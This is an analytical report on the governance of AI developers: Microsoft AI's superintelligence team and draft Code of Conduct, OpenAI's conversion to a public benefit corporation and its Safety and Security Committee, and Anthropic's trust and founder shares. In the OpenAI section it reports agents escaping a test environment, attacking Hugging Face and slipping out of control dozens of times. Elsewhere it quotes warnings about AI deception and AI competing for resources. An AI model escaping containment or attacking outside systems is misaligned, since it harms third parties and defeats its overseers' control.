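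At first Microsoft could not have built a superintelligence either. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing its own AGI research and had capped the computing power it could use to train a model. Suleyman told the magazine that this was "a big limitation" for a business as large as Microsoft. In 2023 he had wanted governments to audit the size of new models and use choke points to slow development. He was nonetheless glad to be rid of the contract's cap, which limited how large a model he could build, though unlike the policy he had wanted, it did not restrict Microsoft's rivals.

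Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their deal in 2025. On 6 November Suleyman announced that he would lead a new group, the MAI Superintelligence Team. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reported that Karén Simonyan, his co-founder at Inflection, would also shift his focus to the project. In the accompanying essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Suleyman defined superintelligence as AI that goes far beyond human performance at all tasks.

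The word "humanist" expresses the safety commitment. *Microsoft AI says it'll make superintelligent AI that won't be terrible* quotes Suleyman's promise that the system would be "carefully calibrated, contextualized, within limits" rather than an unlimited entity "with high degrees of autonomy". Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Suleyman told him that accelerating at all costs "would just be a crazy suicide mission", but also that the company had to find a way to keep accelerating.

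Suleyman had moved from avoiding the most dangerous capabilities to building a very powerful system and restricting it. In 2023 he put the danger of runaway AI about a decade away and said he would step back from autonomy and self-improvement when that became necessary. But *Microsoft AI asegura que la superinteligencia está cerca* (Llopart, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he considered superintelligence close. One might have expected this to prompt the step back he had promised. Suleyman could reply that rivals were building such systems anyway, so a controlled one was better than none. He had used the same argument in 2023 to defend building large models at Inflection.

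Mustafa Suleyman has described two situations in which AI work should stop. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief* reports that Microsoft would halt systems that might go rogue. Business Today's *Stop AI development if…* quotes a November 2026 post in which he wrote that if consciousness began to emerge in training, he "would call for everyone to stop AI development" until developers could design it out.

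Both promises leave important points vague. The first depends on someone deciding that a system might go rogue, and he has not given that decision to anyone outside Microsoft. In the second, he promises to call for a general halt, but not that Microsoft would stop if others refused. That promise also depends on detecting consciousness, and Microsoft considers the science of consciousness "far from settled".

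In the same post, Suleyman also warned that digital minds more capable than humans would be "world-class in persuasion and deception" and might harm people by competing for energy and computing power. In 2023, by contrast, he had thought that talk of AI systems deceiving people was a kind of anthropomorphism.

The fullest written commitment is a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which his division published in September 2026. As Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) explains, the Code would rank above the policies of businesses that deploy Microsoft's models, and those policies would rank above users' instructions. Neither group could override two sets of rules:

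- Absolute Constraints, which forbid help with, among other things, weapons capable of mass casualties, offensive hacking and unlawful mass surveillance.
- Human Control Requirements, under which a model must accept attempts to interrupt, correct or shut it down, and must stay within its authorised scope.

These rules are much more specific than Inflection's stated purpose, which did not mention safety, but Microsoft has not yet trained any model on them. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that the company opened a six-week consultation and planned to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026, which would guide its models from 2027. The company asked the public, among other things, how to "continue to accelerate progress" while keeping the necessary safety constraints.

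### What anyone could enforce

Microsoft is an ordinary corporation, incorporated in Washington State, so its charter does not require its directors to weigh the public benefit. Suleyman runs a division there, and his superiors can overrule or replace him.

| Commitment | Form | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection's public benefit | Charter | Shareholders who own enough stock to sue |
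| No work on superintelligence, autonomy or self-improvement (2023) | Interview | Nobody |
| "Humanist" limits on superintelligence (2025) | Essay and interviews | Nobody directly |
| Halting systems that might go rogue | Public statement | Nobody directly |
| Draft Code of Conduct (2026) | Company policy under consultation | Microsoft itself |

The last three rows could gain some indirect legal force. American consumer-protection law forbids companies to deceive their customers, and securities law forbids them to mislead investors. If Microsoft adopted the Code and advertised its models as complying with it while knowing that they did not, a regulator or an investor might have a case. Because that case would rest on the deception, Microsoft could avoid it by changing the Code openly.

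The charter is the only legally binding item in the table, but it leaves directors wide discretion. If Suleyman wanted to abandon a training run that had cost $500 million because the model resisted correction, Microsoft's board could lawfully back him or overrule him. A PBC's board could do the same, provided it first considered the people affected and the public benefit. The move to Microsoft therefore removed the board's duty to consider the public's interests, but little else that a court would have enforced.

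### How the founders and their critics explain the move

Neither founder's known explanations of the deal address the public benefit. When the deal was announced, Hoffman stressed investors' returns, while the CMA heard about the team's ambitions. Hoffman has since presented Inflection as a continuation of the company he helped found. In its July 2026 announcement, he said that AI should amplify people, not replace them, and added, "That's the principle Pi was built on."

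In 2023 Suleyman argued to 80,000 Hours that safety work has to happen "at the coalface". This is a better justification for the move than any either man has given. If the argument is right, Microsoft could offer him newer systems and more resources for that work than a start-up with a struggling chatbot. The argument doesn't depend on a company's legal form, so a reader who accepts it has no particular reason to regret that he left a PBC.

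In that interview he also raised the misuse of centralised power, and called this and the spread of dangerous tools to everyone "equally bad". This concern fits the move less well, because when he joined Microsoft, one of the world's largest companies absorbed the staff of an independent developer.

The paperback of Suleyman and Bhaskar's *The Coming Wave* has a new afterword and identifies Suleyman as chief executive of Microsoft AI, which is part of an ordinary corporation. It keeps the chapter on ten steps towards containment, which in the original edition called for companies to combine profit with a social purpose.

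Early critics focused mostly on competition. Robison called the deal "the most important non-acquisition in AI", and GZERO's *An inflection point for Microsoft* described what was left of Inflection as the "remaining husk". The company has proved more durable than that phrase suggests, but it has not regained its former place among AI developers.

Later discussion turned to whether Suleyman's new commitments were sincere. A contributor who shared Suleyman's essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong expected some readers to accuse Suleyman of "safety washing", or using talk of safety as publicity. The contributor thought the essay was an honest attempt to grapple with the future, but worried that Suleyman would end up dismissing every ethical concern about digital minds. Suleyman's November 2026 post partly confirms this worry. He wrote that concern for welfare should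 go to humans, animals and the environment, but that he would change his view if evidence of conscious AI emerged.

### Where the purpose went

On a generous reading, Inflection's purpose moved to Microsoft with the people who believed in it. The draft Code supports this reading. It bars models from claiming to have feelings or consciousness, partly because, in Microsoft's words, training models to imitate such states "increases the challenge of containment, control, and alignment". Containment is the central idea of Suleyman's book, and it now appears in Microsoft's draft rules. If Microsoft puts the Code into practice, many more people will use systems built under it than used Pi.

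But most of the concerns that moved to Microsoft were Suleyman's before Inflection existed. He had pressed for outside oversight at DeepMind years earlier, and he would probably have brought the same concerns to Microsoft from any other employer. The commitments specific to Inflection carried over less well. He no longer avoids superintelligence, and the duty to balance interests does not apply to Microsoft.

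The evidence better supports the opposite reading, that the charter's purpose no longer applied to the people and most of the capacity to build advanced AI once they left Inflection. The purpose is still legally in force at the company, even though shareholders with a majority of the votes could have removed it at any time since the deal. Inflection also comes closer to Suleyman's 2023 description of a company that builds a personal AI and does not pursue superintelligence, though a lack of money may explain that as well as principle does.

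This gives limited support to the claim by Michael Dorff's publisher that benefit status helps protect a mission when leadership changes. Inflection is a doubtful test of that claim because Hoffman, one of the three founders who chose the purpose, never left the board. The purpose has also been easy to keep, since it was broad enough to cover a business tool in 2024 and a family organiser in 2026.

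The generous reading would have stronger support if Microsoft decided to abandon or hold back a valuable system because it broke Suleyman's limits. No such decision is publicly known. The first real opportunity for one may come when the company starts training models on the final Code and finds that one of the Code's rules makes them less useful to paying customers.

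## OpenAI's conversion to a public benefit corporation

OpenAI began as a charity, unlike Inflection, which was a business with a purpose written into its charter from the start. OpenAI took in investors when donations fell short and became a PBC in October 2025. Its history is the longest test so far of whether an organization keeps to its purpose when it needs capital, and of who defends that purpose when the need becomes urgent.

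### A charity takes in investors

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its articles of incorporation committed it to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity rather than to advancing "the private gain of any person", as *An Open Letter* points out. The letter is from Not For Private Gain, a campaign by AI policy lawyers and a former OpenAI employee.

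The nonprofit had no owners who could sell it or demand a dividend, and therefore no shares to offer investors. Its founders announced $1 billion in pledges, but OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million in donations, far less than it needed for computers and researchers.

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could raise money from investors and pay them a limited return. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything their stake earned beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board managed the subsidiary, whose operating agreement placed the mission above profit. Microsoft, the largest investor, had rights to OpenAI's technology but not to AGI, so the nonprofit could still have decided not to sell AGI.

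On paper, this mission lock was stronger than anything in Delaware's PBC statute. The directors answered to no shareholders and had to put the mission ahead of profit rather than balance the two.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The board used its power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who resigned that day.

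Investors had no vote on Altman's dismissal, and some considered suing. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wished to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and only one of the four directors who had dismissed him, D'Angelo, kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair.

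The episode fits the theory of amoral drift, but it is an imperfect test of whether a board can put safety before money. A law firm's review concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. However, the new directors commissioned that review, and the old directors gave no full public explanation at the time. Whatever their reasons, the old directors had the legal authority to act but lacked the employees' support.

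### The money that came with a condition

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, the money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more traditional company in which investors could own shares with no cap on their profits.

Unlike a shareholder, a lender can demand repayment. If the conversion failed, OpenAI would owe billions of dollars to investors it would probably need again for its next funding round. The investors did not have to replace any directors to get what they wanted, because OpenAI had already agreed to the terms.

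Kathleen Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on 9 October. On 27 December OpenAI published its plan, under which a new PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire its own staff for charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder, with a proposed stake that press reports put at about $30 billion.

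Delaware's PBC statute did not prevent this plan, since it does not require a company to have a controller. The objection was based on charity law. In April 2025 Not For Private Gain argued in its open letter to Jennings and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, that control over how AGI is built was essential to the nonprofit's purpose, and that directors who gave it up would breach their duty to the public and exceed their legal powers. By this argument, no payment could have made up for the loss of control, just as a trust set up to protect a particular forest could not fulfil its purpose by selling the trees and funding schools. A separate group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta the same month.

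In February 2025 Musk led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit, and the board refused. The Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, partly to defend against such a bid.

On 5 May OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control but kept its plan to remove the profit caps. In a letter to Bonta ten days later, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the petition had advanced "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. Critics were still dissatisfied. Not For Private Gain warned that directors of a PBC would have no primary duty to the mission unless the new charter gave them one, as the subsidiary's existing operating agreement did. Otherwise, even directors appointed by the nonprofit would have to weigh investors' returns when considering whether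 to delay a model.

Negotiations lasted until the autumn. Jennings retained outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to check whether the nonprofit was getting a fair deal. On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed its recapitalisation, a reorganisation of who owned which shares and rights. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC.

### Who appoints the directors

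Both attorneys general agreed not to object to the deal, on conditions, but neither formally approved it. The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains Bonta's conditions, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises Jennings's. The two sets of conditions overlap almost completely.

The Foundation holds Class N shares, which give its board the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and the power to remove them. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated purpose, sell the company or its material assets, create most new kinds of voting shares, or amend its charter in ways that disadvantage the Class N holder.

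The one power investors kept over the board was a vote on removing directors. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which draws on the PBC's charter, shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the Foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation owned 26% of the company at closing. If votes follow ownership, removing a director the Foundation supported would have taken about nine-tenths of the remaining votes, and could not have succeeded without Microsoft. The Foundation would then choose the replacement.

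These protections last only as long as the Foundation keeps its Class N shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up.

The approval rights cover a sale of the company but probably not a licence-and-hire deal like Inflection's. The published conditions also would not prevent a repeat of Microsoft's job offers of November 2023.

### When the mission comes first

The most unusual condition is that on "safety and security issues", the charter requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The clause relies on section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which allows a charter to depart from the usual rules on how a board manages a company.

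The ordinary balancing duty applies to every other decision. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* notes that much depends on how directors apply it in practice.

Suppose delaying a new model would cost OpenAI $3 billion in sales. The directors must ignore the lost sales if they are delaying the model because it is too good at breaking into computer systems. They can probably consider the lost sales if the concern is that the model would put many people out of work, because job losses do not obviously fall under safety or security. Not For Private Gain calls it regrettable that the clause does not explicitly cover lobbying, where a company's commercial interests may also conflict with its mission.

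Enforcement is another weak point, because investors would rarely have a reason to sue over a breach of this clause. The Foundation is the shareholder that would have a reason, but most of its directors also sit on the company's board and would be suing themselves.

### What the Safety and Security Committee may halt

The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which reviews how OpenAI develops and releases its models. The conditions require it to remain a committee of the nonprofit. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, may attend meetings of the PBC's board but may not be a member of that board.

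The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model has met the thresholds in OpenAI's own safety policy. Under the memorandum, the Foundation and the PBC would also sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. According to 80,000 Hours, the committee had four members in late 2025.

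The committee oversees development as well as deployment, but how far its power extends beyond releases is uncertain. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. The distinction between development and release became important in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some of the models involved were unreleased, so a power to halt only releases would have applied too late.

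There is some evidence that the committee uses its power. Kolter testified in 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay, and that its questions had delayed other models. He said nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026) welcomed this but noted that OpenAI had not disclosed when or why the delays happened. The lack of resistance may also mean that the delays did OpenAI little harm.

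After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. The campaign could not find out whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes, which began in May. It also could not find any Foundation staff employed to help the committee's part-time members supervise a company with thousands of employees.

### What the attorneys general can still do

States have authority over the conversion because they supervise charities. California law makes the attorney general primarily responsible for protecting charitable assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that operate there. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

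California's memorandum adds some practical tools:

- Members of the Foundation's board must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior staff of the PBC every quarter.
- The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new purpose, a reduction in its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California.
- The attorney general may hire experts to review such a step and charge the cost to the Foundation.
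- A court in San Francisco will settle disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

If the Foundation's directors proposed to give up control, Bonta would have three weeks' notice but no veto. That would give him time to go to court, where he would have to persuade a judge that the directors were breaching their duties. By contrast, no official had a right to be told of Inflection's deal with Microsoft in order to protect the company's public purpose.

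The PBC must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which Delaware's statute does not require. The first report was due around the end of October 2026, and OpenAI had not published it as of September.

Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement argues that the attorneys general may end up supervising OpenAI more in practice, even though their formal authority has shrunk. The charity they oversee used to run the whole business and now has only limited powers over it. But the attorneys general now have specific promises to enforce and regular meetings where they can ask about them.

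### Who owns OpenAI

At closing, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, a stake worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later at a set price. It pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If OpenAI issued no new shares, that increase would make the company worth more than $5 trillion. OpenAI has not published how many shares the Foundation would get.

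Before the conversion, the nonprofit reportedly owned only about 2% of the business, but it was entitled to all profits above the investors' caps. The two positions are hard to compare. If OpenAI becomes a large but ordinary success, the new 26% stake is worth far more than the old 2%. If it becomes the most valuable company in history, the outcome the caps were meant for, the old arrangement might have given the public much more.

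Later fundraising seems to have diluted the Foundation. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion by June 2026. At that valuation, a 26% stake would have been worth about $222 billion. In September, Not For Private Gain put the stake at close to $200 billion. If both figures are based on the same share price, the Foundation owned between 23% and 24%, but the figures are rounded and may be based on different prices.

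The Foundation's power to appoint directors comes with its Class N shares, so diluting its stake does not affect that power. Dilution does make it easier for other shareholders to remove directors. If the Foundation's stake fell to 20%, they would need five-sixths of the remaining votes instead of nine-tenths.

### Two readings of the result

OpenAI emphasises continuity. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) wrote that "the nonprofit remains in control of the for-profit." The two organisations have the same mission, and the business's success pays for the charity's work, starting with a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. OpenAI calls the arrangement the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry.

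In a 2025 statement, the Not For Private Gain campaign called the revised plan "a substantial improvement" on the first but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". The table summarizes the campaign's comparison.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ranks above profit | Yes | No | On safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the business | None | Appoints directors, approves safety decisions |
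| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Profits above a cap | Go to the nonprofit | No cap | No cap |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, as reported | About $30 billion, as reported | 26%, about $130 billion |
| Attorneys general oversee | The business, through the nonprofit | The nonprofit only | The nonprofit's powers and 20 commitments |

OpenAI and its critics mostly agree about the terms of the conversion but disagree about what "control" means. OpenAI uses the word for the nonprofit's power to choose the directors, while the critics use it for the nonprofit's earlier authority to run the business for the mission's sake and to keep AGI off the market if that was best for humanity.

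OpenAI's definition of control roughly follows company law, and by that standard its claim that the Foundation controls the company is accurate. The definition critics use is closer to the original promise. What the Foundation can do with its control depends heavily on who sits on its board.

The Foundation's wealth also complicates its oversight of safety. A safety delay that cut OpenAI's value by 5% would have cost the Foundation $6.5 billion at closing. Its directors do not personally receive that money, but they might reasonably consider the medical research it could fund. Not For Private Gain makes a similar point about the warrant, which rewards speed and could bias decisions about releasing models.

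### One board in two rooms

At closing, all of the Foundation's eight directors except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. OpenAI says this arrangement avoids fragmented governance and keeps the mission and the business advancing together.

Overlap between the boards helps because shared directors know what the company is planning, and the old board's isolation was part of its trouble in 2023. But these directors must decide what is good for investors and the mission, then judge whether their own decision should stand. When CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, asked how OpenAI would keep the Foundation independent, the company did not respond, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

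The conditions required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. In July 2026 OpenAI added two directors to both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who each run a financial company that is an OpenAI customer. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano only to the Foundation's board. He is an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI and later advised the American government.

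*OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the deal, concedes that Christiano's appointment met the requirement about six weeks before the deadline. California's memorandum refers to "at least one current" director, and OpenAI had written that a Foundation director would "transition" off the PBC's board. Appointing a newcomer instead left nine of the eleven directors on both boards. But a newcomer with Christiano's background may strengthen the Foundation more than a reassigned director would have.

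The report card grades OpenAI as meeting the minimum on nonprofit control "but not the intent". It also lists directors' outside interests. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares in the chip maker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, but the board itself decides which directors are.

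Several of the Foundation's directors stand to gain from OpenAI's growth through outside interests. This does not prove that anyone decided badly, but it weakens the argument that a controller without a financial stake in the company protects its mission.

### The missing word "safely"

OpenAI's tax return for 2023 described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", unconstrained by a need to generate financial return. The next return dropped "safely" and the phrase about financial return, and stated the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The report card treats the change as part of the restructuring.

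The change has less legal effect than the headlines suggested. A charity's certificate of incorporation defines its mission, which its tax return only describes, and the passage critics quoted from OpenAI's certificate in April 2025 already lacked the word. The attorneys general bound OpenAI to the purpose in the certificate and required the PBC to publish the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles that includes long-term safety. Not For Private Gain considered the promise to keep the mission unchanged fulfilled.

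The change in wording is mainly evidence of how OpenAI wishes to describe itself. OpenAI removed the phrase about financial return around the time it gave investors ordinary shares, which made the description more accurate.

The report card also counts four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over roughly two years. That period began before the conversion, so the conversion cannot explain all of the dissolutions.

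Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review is more useful because it checks each condition. Of 20 commitments, it found that OpenAI had kept five and presumably kept eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It listed three as potentially broken, which were considering only the mission in safety decisions, giving the Foundation enough staff and resources, and having a majority of independent directors. The other four were partly met, unclear or not yet due. Outsiders could confirm mainly formal commitments, such as the location of the headquarters. The commitments that matter most to safety depend on documents and meetings that are not public.

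### Musk's suit and California's

Musk, who had helped found and fund OpenAI before leaving its board in 2018, sued in 2024. He argued that its leaders had betrayed the charitable purpose for which he had given money. The case went to trial in the spring of 2026, and he lost because he had sued too late. The verdict did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its donors or whether the conversion was lawful.

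Asked at trial whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, Taylor answered that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The PBC does employ the safety researchers, but the attorneys general left the nonprofit in charge of safety because they did not want to rely on the PBC alone.

A donor's suit that fails because it was filed too late does not necessarily limit the states, which were not parties to it. On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued both the Foundation and the PBC over the Hugging Face attack. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested dangerous models without enough supervision. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times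 during testing, and that it gave the state little beyond public information in response to subpoenas.

If that last allegation is true, the regular meetings set up by the memorandum had not given Bonta's office the information it wanted. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and said the company would keep sharing information with Bonta's office.

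Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The complaint's caption cites California's statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance, which the state could also use against an ordinary corporation.

### The stock-market listing

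OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026. In September, Altman ruled out listing that year because of concerns about AI safety, calling the idea "ill-advised", according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026) reports that OpenAI is expected to list by early 2027.

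A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. OpenAI would need the Foundation's approval to create most new voting shares or to cut the Foundation's Class N rights, and the Foundation would have to warn Bonta before any cut to those rights. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm publicly that these rights and the Safety and Security Committee's contract will remain in place after a listing.

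At a valuation of $852 billion, a public listing would cut the stake shareholders need to sue over the balancing duty from about $17 billion to $2 million, though the safe harbour would still protect the directors. The share price may have a larger effect, because it would show every day how investors viewed the latest safety decision.

### Charity law or company law

The attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI because it was a charity. The California memorandum cites the state's law on supervising charitable trusts, and Jennings acted for the nonprofit's beneficiaries. Under PBC law alone, only large shareholders could have sued over the December 2024 plan, and the investors among them had asked for a conversion.

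The conditions themselves support the same conclusion. They override the balancing duty on safety matters, require public reports, and keep a controller in place, none of which the PBC statute requires.

Charity law was probably not the only cause of the retreat. Musk's bid gave OpenAI's managers a separate reason to want a friendly holder of special votes, and former employees and civic groups kept the issue in the news. These influences cannot be completely separated, but an attorney general who went to court might have delayed the closing, which campaigners and rivals could not have done on their own. Taylor acknowledged that OpenAI made several changes because of its talks with the two offices.

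The PBC form made the safety concession easier to write down once OpenAI had been forced to make it, because the safety clause extends a duty that already includes the public.

Charity law did not stop the nonprofit from losing its management of the business, its claim on profits above the caps, or its authority over AGI. Investors got the ordinary shares they had asked for in 2024. The purpose survived that demand, in a narrower form, because two public officials had the legal standing to defend it.

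Most AI developers could not count on the same protection. A start-up that begins as a PBC holds no charitable assets, so no attorney general has a special duty to protect its purpose when investors want it changed. A founder could get that protection by starting with a nonprofit, but would then face the shortage of money that led OpenAI to take on investors in 2019.

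## Anthropic's trust, founder share and stock-market listing

Seven people who had left OpenAI in 2020 founded Anthropic as a PBC in 2021. To guard the company's purpose without setting up a charity, they created a body of trustees in 2023. The trustees hold special voting shares but have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, and the founders received a special share of their own as part of the listing. Together, the two arrangements keep outside investors from taking control. It is less clear who prevails when the trustees and the founders disagree.

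### The purpose in the charter

Anthropic's charter defines its public benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance" of advanced AI, so that humanity benefits in the long term. The company repeated this definition on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it made public on 26 October.

Anthropic's purpose requires more of directors than Inflection's did, because it covers how the company develops AI as well as what the AI is for. Still, the directors must decide for themselves what "responsible" means. One director could cite the charter in voting to hold back a model that is good at designing viruses, and another could cite it in voting to release the model with safeguards because a less careful rival will sell something similar in two months.

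Anthropic concluded early on that a charter would not be enough. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, its 2023 announcement, the company wrote that PBC status allows directors to balance public interests against shareholder value but does not make them "directly accountable to other stakeholders" or align their incentives with the public's interests. Scholars who call the form too weak make much the same criticism. Anthropic wanted a structure that would supply the missing accountability "at key junctures", when its decisions would have consequences far beyond the company.

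### The trustees and their share

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees, and Anthropic wanted them to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so neither investors nor managers formally choose them. Their power comes from a special class of stock called Class T, which pays no dividends and cannot be sold by the trustees.

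Anthropic phased in the trustees' power to elect directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees could at first elect one of the company's five directors. That number would rise to two and then three, a majority, as time passed or as Anthropic reached certain fundraising milestones. They also gained a right to advance notice of some important board actions.

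By October 2026 four of the five trustee seats had occupants. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists them:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June;
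- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the American government on national security and joined in October.

In Anthropic's announcement of his appointment as a trustee, Fontaine called the trust a valuable way to help the company's leadership "navigate critical decisions", which an adviser could do. Unlike members of the advisory council that Google abandoned in 2019, however, the trustees can elect directors.

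The trustees have had little time to use a board majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), describes the board in early October. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with preferred shares had apparently elected Yasmin Razavi. The other four seats belonged to the trust. It had filled three of them with Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The fourth had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Because Narasimhan had joined only in April, directors chosen by the trust seem to have held four of the seven seats for about a month.

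### Five classes of shares

The listing added the founders' share to this structure. In the prospectus Anthropic describes five classes of common stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share, never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | The founders' company, one share | 50.1% on the same matters as Class A | No |
| T | The trust, one share | Elects and removes most directors | No |
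| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |

Class N shares generally become Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unconnected buyer. Anthropic has also set aside roughly 5% of its stock in a fund for charitable purposes. The fund's 846.8 million shares are Class N too, so they carry no votes.

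The Class F share belongs to the Founder LLC, a limited liability company whose members are the seven co-founders. They use it to vote on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each continuing founder has one vote inside the LLC, so four of the seven can direct the share. Dario Amodei would need three of the others to direct it, unlike at companies where one founder holds the deciding votes.

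If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes divide in the same proportion as the public's Class A votes, so ordinary shareholders decide the outcome. For example, one founder might have left and the other six might split three to three over a shareholder proposal. If 70% of the Class A votes favour it, 70% of the Class F votes also count in favour, and the proposal passes.

The founders' ownership is much smaller than their voting power. Each holds a little over 240 million Class A shares, and together they own roughly a tenth of the company. Issuing new stock cannot dilute the Class F share, and Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98% of their stock and keep a say in how to vote the Class F share. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and in an ordinary company they would lose most of their votes by doing so.

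Special founder shares are common. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic is unusual in combining founders who control shareholder votes with trustees who elect most of the board. The company warns that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* notes that the arrangement also makes an unwanted takeover harder. If the board refused a high bid, shareholders who wanted to accept it could not replace the board, because they could not outvote the founders or control the trust's seats.

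### The seventh seat

The trust elects three of the seven directors by itself, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. Shareholders elect another three, which in practice means the founders do. The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that director's appointment or removal, and the AP expects the founders to control the committee. Many summaries of the prospectus count the seventh seat as the trust's and so give it four directors, which is correct only with this qualification.

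Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have independent directors choose its board nominees. It exempts "controlled companies", and Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect a majority of the board. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder, on the nominating committee. That committee limits the trust's power over most of the board.

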